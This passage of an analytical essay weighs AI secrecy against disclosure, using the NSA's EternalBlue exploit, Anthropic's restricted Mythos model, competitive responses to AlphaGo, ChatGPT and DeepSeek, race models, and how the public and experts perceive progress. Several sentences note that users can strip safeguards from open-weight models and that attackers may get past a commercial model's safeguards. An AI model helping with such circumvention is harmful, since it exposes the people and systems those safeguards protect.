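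On 12 May, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computer files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did far more financial damage.

The White House published its revised charter six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about the government hoarding and losing hacking tools. The law article *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) also uses the two attacks to show what is at stake when the government keeps software flaws secret.

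The NSA's secret exploit for a flaw in Microsoft's software is a clear example of a hidden capability that did great harm when someone revealed it. The harm required no new invention, because the attackers got a finished tool that they might not have been able to build themselves. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, most computers would probably have had the fix long before anyone published the exploit.

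But WannaCry also shows that a warning can achieve little. When the attack began, the patch had been available for 59 days and the exploit had been public for four weeks. The patch protected computers against the exploit, but many organisations hadn't installed it, some because they ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with AI works well for rediscovery, because a company that withholds a capability can't stop a rival from building the same thing. The company probably can't tell which of its secrets are safe. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predicted how long a zero-day would stay secret, such as the type of flaw or whether the code was public. They found no statistically significant predictor, though their sample was small. AI methods have mostly leaked faster than the zero-days in RAND's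 collection, so a company should be less confident than an intelligence agency that its secret will last.

Theft is a risk for both stockpiled flaws and hidden AI models. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals an agency's entire collection of flaws, the chance of losing it within five years is 23%, however rarely other people rediscover individual flaws. A company that keeps several unreleased models on its servers runs a similar risk, and each stolen model would give the thief all of its abilities. The theft might not surprise the public, though, because a foreign government that stole a model would probably keep it secret and use it, whereas the Shadow Brokers published what they had.

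Security researchers have a standard way to warn defenders first, called coordinated disclosure. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe it in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*: whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only after a delay that leaves time for a fix. They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because someone else can still find the flaw. An AI company could similarly tell banks, hospitals or software makers what its next model will be able to do to their systems, months before it releases the model.

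### Where it breaks down

Warning people about a dangerous capability is less useful when there is no quick fix. Microsoft could remove the flaw behind EternalBlue with a single update, but no update can protect people from a very persuasive chatbot or from losing their jobs. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, defenders might need new vaccines and better monitoring, which take years. Keeping the capability secret during those years might be safer, but only if people outside the company are using the time to prepare.

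When an agency discloses a zero-day and the maker fixes it, attacks that rely on it gradually stop working, but when a company releases an AI model, more people can use its capabilities, including for attacks. The argument for disclosing most zero-days therefore supports telling people about an AI capability, but not releasing most models.

A zero-day is one flaw in one product, so a board can discuss it on its own. Even then the decision is hard. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that the company struggled to judge the risk from a flaw because it didn't know how many other firms had built the code into medical devices or banking machines. But a general AI model has many abilities, some of which its developer may not have discovered. A company can't easily separate the model's ability to find flaws from its ability to write ordinary software,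 so it usually has to release or withhold both.

Finally, disclosure can teach people how to gain a dangerous capability. A patch gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, but it also protects everyone who installs it. A description of how to train a more capable model would help rivals build one but wouldn't protect anyone.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could itself find zero-days, from general release. It instead gave access to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

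The plan avoids one of the problems with the comparison, because software makers can patch each flaw the model finds, even though nobody can patch the general ability to find flaws. A temporary head start is therefore more useful in cybersecurity than for most other dangerous capabilities. The VEP's board has a similar option, since it can share a flaw with selected organisations only.

The partners seem to have found many flaws, which fits the surge in reports of serious flaws that Epoch AI found in April and May. One of Anthropic's published examples had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. However, Mythos found very little in curl, a heavily checked library.

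Critics questioned whether Mythos was dangerous and why Anthropic had restricted it. Some thought it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which would make the restriction pointless. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, as Big Technology suggested, but a company can have a commercial reason to restrict a model that is also dangerous.

Civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies had a say in the VEP, with nobody representing the public. In Project Glasswing, one company chose who could use the model. Large software makers are a sensible place to start because their patches protect millions of people, but hospitals and small software firms that weren't on the list had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in their software.

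### How long was the head start, and was it used?

If the two companies' models were equal at cybersecurity, the partners had only sixteen days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the partners had longer, since they put Mythos four months further ahead of the cybersecurity trend than GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's models had then improved at the trend's pace, they would have reached Mythos's level in early August, giving the partners about four months. The true figure could easily be months more or less.

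Open-weight models matter more for many attackers because users can remove their safeguards. If these models trail by the six to seven months that Barry estimated for cybersecurity, one as good as Mythos would arrive in October or November 2026. That is the more useful deadline for defenders, although a skilled attacker might get past a commercial model's safeguards sooner.

Sixteen days would be far too short to fix the flaws. The maker has to confirm each one, write a patch and test it, and then users have to install it. Herr and colleagues note that reports can already overwhelm the people who fix the flaws, and that organisations often delay patches for months. WannaCry succeeded 59 days after the patch came out. Skilled attackers can move faster than that. The group in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Four months would be enough for well-run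 companies to fix and update their most important software, but not for everyone else.

Fixing flaws might also achieve less than the totals suggest. Ablon and Bogart explain that when software contains many flaws, removing one gives users only modest protection because an attacker can find another. Each fix is more valuable if flaws are rare. The curl result suggests that careful checking can make serious flaws hard to find, even for a strong model, but the surge in reports elsewhere suggests that most software is far from that point.

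On balance, the partners did use the head start, at least to find flaws. Project Glasswing very likely contributed to the surge in reports. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from having Mythos before anyone else. If earlier public models could have done much of the same work, defenders could have started months sooner, and the credits Anthropic offered for the search mattered as much as the secrecy.

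Whether users are safer depends on how many of the flaws now have patches and how many computers have installed those patches. Counts of reported flaws don't measure either. US intelligence agencies also don't collect data on how many of the flaws they disclose get patched, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

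## Do public demonstrations make competitors speed up?

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it warned software makers that they had flaws to fix, but OpenAI and Google could also read the announcement. Competitors can learn up to three things from a public demonstration: that something is possible, that people want it, and roughly how it works. Just learning that it is possible can redirect their effort. A research director who thinks a goal has a 10% chance of being reachable will fund it lightly, if at all. Once another company reaches it, the director knows it can be done and will find the same spending far more attractive, even if nobody explains the method.

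It is hard to tell from dates whether demonstrations make competitors speed up. Companies and governments take much longer to plan large investments than to announce them, so an investment announced within days of a demonstration was usually already being planned.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, the plan aimed to raise the core AI industry's output to 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times the 2017 level, and to 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) by 2030. These output targets don't show how much the government meant to spend.

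Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. According to Ding, they said the victory made officials immediately reconsider China's AI strategy. Quartz makes the weaker claim that the Go defeats "played a role". Both accounts come from the same New York Times article, which didn't name the professors, so they amount to one piece of testimony.

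The investor Kai-Fu Lee points out in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017. The match almost certainly came too late to influence the plan much. The plan is dated 8 July (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), six weeks after Ke's last game, and ministries need longer than that to agree on a document covering everything from education to defence.

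The 2016 match is a better candidate, but the government was already moving towards AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", a digital policy closely tied to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries publish a robotics plan that runs to 2020 |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| February 2017 | It adds AI as the sixteenth |
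| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national plan |

The megaprojects are some evidence against the Sputnik story, because the Chinese government left AI out when it chose its 15 largest research priorities four months after the match. It may have settled the list before March, or the match may have impressed officials less than the two professors remembered. The White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016, before China added AI to the list. Ding finds evidence that China uses American strategy as a reference point, so the White House document might have influenced officials as much as the Go match did.

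*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to China's tradition of central planning and to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Its explanation does not mention AlphaGo. Chinese technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

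The match therefore probably helped people who already wanted an AI plan get a bigger one sooner. The effect is hard to measure in money. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, and Kai-Fu Lee presents a similar figure for venture capital as investors' response to the plan. But the plan came out in the second half of 2017, when investors had probably already committed much of the money.

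South Korea reacted faster. According to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, the government announced 1 trillion won ($863 million) for AI two days after the match, and President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with convincing the country that AI mattered. Her public statement is better evidence than the accounts of two anonymous advisers. But the government could hardly have arranged a research centre with Samsung, LG and Naver in two days, so the match more likely brought forward an existing plan, and perhaps enlarged it.

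DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January, six weeks before the match. Engineers could learn more from that paper than from the games, but the Korean government made its announcement after the match, so politicians seem to have responded to a famous player losing on television. Programmers had reason to respond to both the paper and the match. By 31 March, a Chinese team was preparing to compete, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016).

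### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google moved staff onto AI products. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March.

Google knew that a system like ChatGPT was possible before OpenAI released it. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, and the company had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021. It kept LaMDA away from most users, partly because the model made things up and Google had a reputation to protect. ChatGPT also made things up, but millions of people used it anyway. Google learned from this that the public wanted a chatbot despite its faults, and that a competitor might use one to take some of its search business.

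Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, which explains how Google could announce it within 68 days of ChatGPT's release. In the terms of the earlier model, ChatGPT reduced Google's internal lead *d* before it could have much affected the pace of research *g*. Google released Bard sooner than it had wanted to, and perhaps with less testing, which is the usual complaint about races, but the release also let the public see more of what Google already had.

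Google's investment did not jump until 2024, by which time it had several other reasons to build. Its parent company, Alphabet, put $31.5 billion into data centres and other capital investment in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but newspapers had described talks about the investment in October 2022, a month before the release.

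Even so, the evidence that the demonstration caused the response is stronger for Google than for China's plan. Google already had the technology and had chosen not to release it widely, but it changed its mind within weeks of the demonstration.

### DeepSeek R1 and the American response

When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, it published the model's parameters and a paper on the method, so competitors could learn all three things at once. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

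Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, on 31 January. But it had announced the model in December and promised it for around the end of January, so R1 can't have changed the date by much.

The large investments announced that month also began earlier. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years, the day after R1 came out, so they must have begun arranging it before the release. Meta's plan for $60–65 billion followed on 24 January and Alphabet's for $75 billion on 4 February. The dates can't show whether R1 made executives more determined to spend, but they do show that an apparently cheap rival did not persuade these companies to spend less.

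R1 had a clearer effect on openness. Altman admitted on 31 January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI had hidden most of its models' reasoning from users, but began showing more of it in early February. In August the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. DeepSeek's publication probably pushed OpenAI to publish more, whereas people usually fear that a race will lead companies to publish less.

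The US government tried to slow the competitor down. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules. Officials had discussed such a restriction before R1's release, so this too may have been an old plan that became easier to approve.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic demonstrated Mythos in April 2026, rivals learned mainly that a model could be this good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They didn't know the method, and because Anthropic restricted access, they couldn't study the model as customers or train on its answers.

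Anthropic's announcement of Mythos could at most have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The release came sixteen days later, which is far too short a time to train and test a frontier model, and Big Technology was already asking about OpenAI's next model, "Spud", when Anthropic made the announcement.

The announcement does not seem to have sped up OpenAI's research, at least at first. Faster research should have made its later models improve unusually quickly, but OpenAI's ECI score rose at the industry's normal pace from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. A general index might not show a shift of research towards cybersecurity, and Astra did turn out to be very strong in that field. But a company with a steadily improving general model would probably have reached that level anyway.

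### When does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model what happens when competitors can see each other's strength. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

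e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. Luck matters a lot when *m* is low, but even a small lead nearly guarantees victory when *m* is high. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity.

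If two equally capable states have an enmity of 0.9 and both choose full safety, each can expect a payoff of 0.55. If one of them then cuts its safety to 0.8 and *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 55%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.48. In a decisive race, where *m* is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its expected payoff to 0.72.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. In the public race, states that discover a wide gap compete less, because the leader can be careful with little risk of losing and the laggard has little chance of winning. But those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, *η*, up to a maximum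 of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes disaster impossible, while a gap of 0.09 makes it 90% likely.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on *m*. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above it. The difference can be small. In the extreme case, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of 63% if capabilities are public and 65% if they are private. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk is 38% if they are public and 30% if they are private. The typical gap between competitors therefore affects the risk more here than whether they know each other's capabilities.

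A third scenario, in which states don't know even their own capability, is never riskier than the private one. This has little practical use, because a developer that tests its models can hardly avoid learning how good they are.

Frontier AI has some features of the dangerous case. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most language models are, and the leading companies are close together. They also find that risk rises when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, which seems true of AI companies that all run powerful models. However, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies would still want to hurry but no single lead would decide the race.

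The model also leaves out the most obvious way to speed up, spending more. Each state's budget is fixed and both are already in the race, so nobody can respond to a demonstration as South Korea did. It also treats *m* as constant, although a demonstration could raise it. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once scientists had narrowed them down, the United States could predict its progress much better, and by 1944 it was spending 0.4% of its GDP on the project. A rival's success can similarly convince everyone that more effort will produce results. The model may therefore understate the danger of showing for the first time that something is possible.

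### The danger of overestimating a rival

Secrecy can also start a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four, and the United States had 40. The Americans learned of their mistake that year but still built more than a thousand by 1965.

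Emery-Xu and colleagues use this "missile gap" as one of four historical illustrations.

| What rivals know | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities are public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 and set off no regional race, because its neighbours didn't know how far behind they were. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public, and the United States, which had given its satellite programme a low priority, put a satellite into orbit four months later. These cases fit the model, perhaps too neatly, since the same people chose and sorted them. The United States was also wrong to think it faced a "large gap" in the missile race, because it was actually ahead.

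An AI company that can't see its rivals' internal models may overestimate them, as OpenAI reportedly did when it guessed who else knew its reasoning method. Vague disclosures can have the same effect as Khrushchev's boast. A competitor who saw only Anthropic's chart of the gains with Mythos might have thought Anthropic was far ahead of everyone, but the industry-wide index did not support that.

Accurate information can also come too late to stop a project. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany had lost the race.

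### Which kinds of visibility cost the most?

A public demonstration probably speeds up competitors most when it is the first to show that something new is possible or that millions of people want it. Such a demonstration can bring in new competitors and lead existing ones to change their plans, as ChatGPT did at Google. Keeping the method secret only partly helps, because strong competitors may already be close to finding it, as DeepSeek was when o1-preview came out.

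Publishing a method alarms the public less than a demonstration does, but it gives away more of the developer's advantage because it mainly helps competitors who already want to build the same thing. Bostrom had this worry about sharing code and science.

Regular test results from models on a known trend should speed competitors up much less. Competitors already expect next quarter's model to be a few points better, so confirming it gives them little reason to change their plans. If the results show a wide gap, a weaker competitor may even feel less pressure to speed up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology, a laggard with little capability does not use the technology unless it catches up. Results that reveal a very close race are the exception, and companies in that position might do better to give exact scores to a regulator than to each other.

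Information about safety practices and intentions could make a race less dangerous. Askell and colleagues treat careful development as worthwhile only if others are likely to be careful too. Suppose a company assigns a value of 10 to both it and its rival being careful, 0 to being the only careful one, 8 to being the only careless one, and 4 to both being careless. It should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 67%. If a demonstration shows that the race is closer than the company thought, and the value of being the only careless one rises to 9, that threshold rises to 80%. Showing competitors how a model was tested, or letting an inspector confirm the testing, can make them more confident that its developer is careful without revealing how to build the model.

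## Does gradual release show outsiders what is coming?

Gradual release works as a warning only if people who use or read about one model come to expect roughly what the next ones will do. Google studied ChatGPT closely because the product threatened its business. Most people have no such reason to examine each new model, so a system can be on sale for months before they realise how good it is.

### The "slowdown" of late 2024

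On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did very well on ARC-AGI. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reports that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks. Around the time of the announcement, the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely gives examples rather than a count of articles, and the Christmas holidays may explain some of the lack of coverage.

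The headlines had some basis. In November, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. OpenAI's flat log-perplexity figures from that period fit his remark, but they did not capture the large gains from reasoning. Reporters had good information about progress from larger models and applied it to every source of progress.

The public could not use o3 until April 2025, so its muted reception is better evidence about announcements than about releases. But o1 was already on sale when o3 was announced, and it had been the first AI system to beat human specialists on a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model of June 2023 had scored barely above chance on the same questions. Lovely points out that few people do graduate-level science, while anyone could see that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

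Editors also had reasons to be careful. Lovely's article originally cited a paper that MIT has since retracted, and the magazine later removed the reference.

### What can an ordinary user notice?

A year later, the problem had grown. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI increasingly found better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Existing models were already good enough for questions such as which film to watch. The clearest gains of 2025 were in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, but most journalists and policymakers never used them. METR's time horizon for the best model it had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in about a year.

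The report is second-hand and concerns one company's users, but Epoch AI's formula for test scores shows why it is plausible. Suppose one person asks questions of difficulty 120 and another asks questions of difficulty 145, with *a* again at 0.5. Both switch from a model with ability 130 to one with ability 150, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The first person's success rate rises from 99.3% to nearly 100%, which that person is unlikely to notice. The second person's rises from less than 0.1% to 92%. The numbers are invented, but anyone whose questions the old model could already answer is likewise unlikely to notice the improvement.

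### Do small steps hide a large change?

Transformer also suggests that progress in 2025 was harder to see because it came in increments, although they added up to something huge. This could happen if people compare each model only with the one before it. Suppose a user notices only improvements of at least five ECI points. If models improve by 3.75 points each quarter, this user would miss every step, even though the model would be 30 points better after two years. Someone who compared each model with the one from a year earlier would see a 15-point difference every time.

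The evidence for this effect is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Since they had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating had risen by 0.39 levels among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public.

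At 14 points a year, the best public models would have gained more than 10 ECI points in those nine months. The public may have missed this gain, as the small-steps theory predicts, or may have expected it and so had no reason to change its forecast for 2040.

But large steps have not obviously been better at showing outsiders what is coming. Anthropic announced Mythos as a "striking leap" thirteen days before the second survey opened, and the public's average still hardly moved. The news sites that ignored o3 were also ignoring a big improvement. Neither model was available to most people at the time, so these cases don't show how the public would react to a much better model that it could try. They do suggest that the size of the steps matters less than whether people encounter the new ability in their own lives.

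### The case for hands-on use

Defenders of gradual release can reply that far more people still learn from a product than from a paper or a table of scores. ChatGPT is their best example. Google had shown a conversational model in 2021 with little effect on what most people thought about AI, but millions changed their minds after typing a few questions into ChatGPT.

Programmers had a similar experience with coding agents in 2025. Some experienced users thought Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Transformer called this an overstatement that hinted at something real, and expected more people to see the change in 2026 as coding agents affected the wider economy.

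But people who use a system mainly learn what it can do for them now, not how fast the technology is improving. They can even misjudge how much it helps them now, like the programmers in METR's 2025 trial who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

FRI's survey also shows that people can worry about AI without expecting it to improve quickly. The public's median forecast for when an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Yet only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is therefore a poor sign that someone understands how fast it is improving. These figures don't separate heavy users of AI from people who avoid it, so they can't show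 whether familiarity makes people more or less worried.

### Do experts do better?

Specialists read the papers and know the benchmarks, so they should benefit most from openness. FRI has asked them for forecasts precise enough to check.

| What panellists forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
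| Best score on the same test, end of 2030 | Experts 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. An earlier paper from the institute found the same kind of error on three other benchmarks.

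The percentages make the coding result look more dramatic than it is. The hard subset had only 15 problems, according to a note below the post, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the experts had expected about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast for 2030 is harder to defend, because it allowed five years for a gain of a few problems.

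The experts also disagreed with one another, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a much higher score, at least 60% by 2030.

Out-of-date data probably caused much of the error in the time-horizon question. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would take a doubling about every seven months, only a little slower than the fourfold rise in 2025 (measured at 50% success). But Anthropic had already announced Mythos, and METR added it to the chart three days before the survey closed. A forecaster who had allowed for Mythos at the start would have expected most of the year's growth to appear within weeks.

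The public's guess of 3 hours was close to the experts' 3.4, so expertise made little difference here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that subject specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. It covered 38 questions on several subjects, including AI, climate and nuclear war, which 169 people had answered in 2022. Specialists don't seem to predict their own field much better than skilled generalists do.

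### Who was surprised by METR's findings?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. The report divided well-informed readers. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face attack. Others, including Greenblatt and METR's own team, had expected much less.

thezvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. People inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had put estimates in its system cards. In his view, anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

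Someone could reasonably have doubted Anthropic's figure in September and believed the same figure from METR in November. Insiders have commercial reasons to say that their research is going well, so a careful reader should discount what they say. METR is an outside evaluator and had seen the internal data, so the figure deserves more weight coming from METR.

Some of the evidence had been public for a long time. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reported that heavy users among the company's staff estimated a median speedup from AI of 2x and a mean above 3x. In *wunan's Shortform*, the commenter wunan was surprised to see so little discussion of this. But the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose summary wunan quotes, had read the card and suspected that the figures were inflated, which is a sensible view of that kind of survey.

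Anthropic's April 2026 chart also showed a 1.86-fold steepening with the break at Opus 4.5, almost the same as METR's figure seven months later. Most attention went to the other break, which gave *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* its title. Too few models followed either break for anyone to know which ratio would last, so singling out the match with METR relies partly on hindsight.

Todd looked at the public evidence that spring and judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. After METR's report, nostalgebraist argued that the change at Anthropic is visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal models, though he describes the data as sparse and noisy. The acceleration was easier to find in the public scores once people knew it was there.

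Readers still disagree about what caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers faster. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both quadruple, progress quadruples, but quadrupling labour alone would only double it. Allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, while METR tentatively puts it at 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but this is compatible with faster growth in the compute used for experiments. The lower share matters for forecasting because a company can run out of money for computers even if its AI researchers keep improving.

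### Three ways to be surprised

These cases involve three different failures, and people often blame secrecy for all of them.

| Why people were surprised | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The data were hidden | Test scores of Anthropic's three unreleased models | Disclosure |
| The data were public, but few people read them | Staff estimates in the Opus 4.5 system card | Someone to find and explain them |
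| People read the data and drew the wrong conclusion | Reports of a slowdown in late 2024 | Better measurements and forecasts |

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The hidden data mattered because a reader could have taken the public wording, though accurate, to mean a speedup of 1.2 or 1.9.

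Secrecy explains less of the surprise in November. Someone who still expected a speedup of 1.2 when METR published its figure of 1.9 would have cut their error by about 70% by using the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card instead.

It explains much more for someone who had seen only the models on sale, because readers of the system card also had results from inside Anthropic. ETV Bharat reports McCandlish's remark that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. People can test a released model, but that doesn't show them how quickly its successors are improving.

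Openness removes the first cause of surprise but does little about the second. It can even make the second worse, because a system card may run to hundreds of pages and give the important number in only one paragraph.

### Reading the same data and disagreeing

The third cause is the hardest to remove, because people can go wrong in either direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's forecast for AI progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to faster. He had also expected AI to manage programming tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check, but the true ratio seems to be around 20.

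In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam describes the opposite error. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at real tasks their own staff give it. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizon are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

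Part of that gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the company figures reflect specialists' time, the remaining gap could be only three- or fourfold. Even so, Naam and Redwood Research together show that a single time horizon is a poor guide to other kinds of work. The horizon might be 20 times the headline figure for easily checked tasks and 1/33 of it for messy ones, a range of more than 600-fold (though the two comparisons use different success rates).

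People also choose different evidence. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated from public information, in *Automating AI Research*, a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In the same weeks, the median expert on FRI's panel expected AGI in 2050, if it arrived this century.

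The two forecasts concern different events. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a higher bar than automating AI research. Clark also can't set aside what he knows from inside Anthropic, even when he cites only public sources. But definitions alone can't explain a difference of more than twenty years, unless one expects AI that can build its successors to take decades to master other office work.

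More releases would not settle this disagreement. The OpenAI and Google data come closer to settling it, because they measure how AI performs on the work both sides are arguing about, and OpenAI has published its data month by month. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of similar quality.

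## When people see progress coming, do they prepare?

Advance warning is useful only if people act on it. Bostrom gave no example of a society that used foresight well, but the public record on AI since 2019 is now long enough to look for one.

Here, preparation means that a binding rule is in force, a defence is in use, an institution has the staff and powers to act, or the people in charge have rehearsed a plan. Hearings, speeches and newly introduced bills don't count, because they show that politicians have noticed a problem but don't protect anyone from it.

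### How societies adapt

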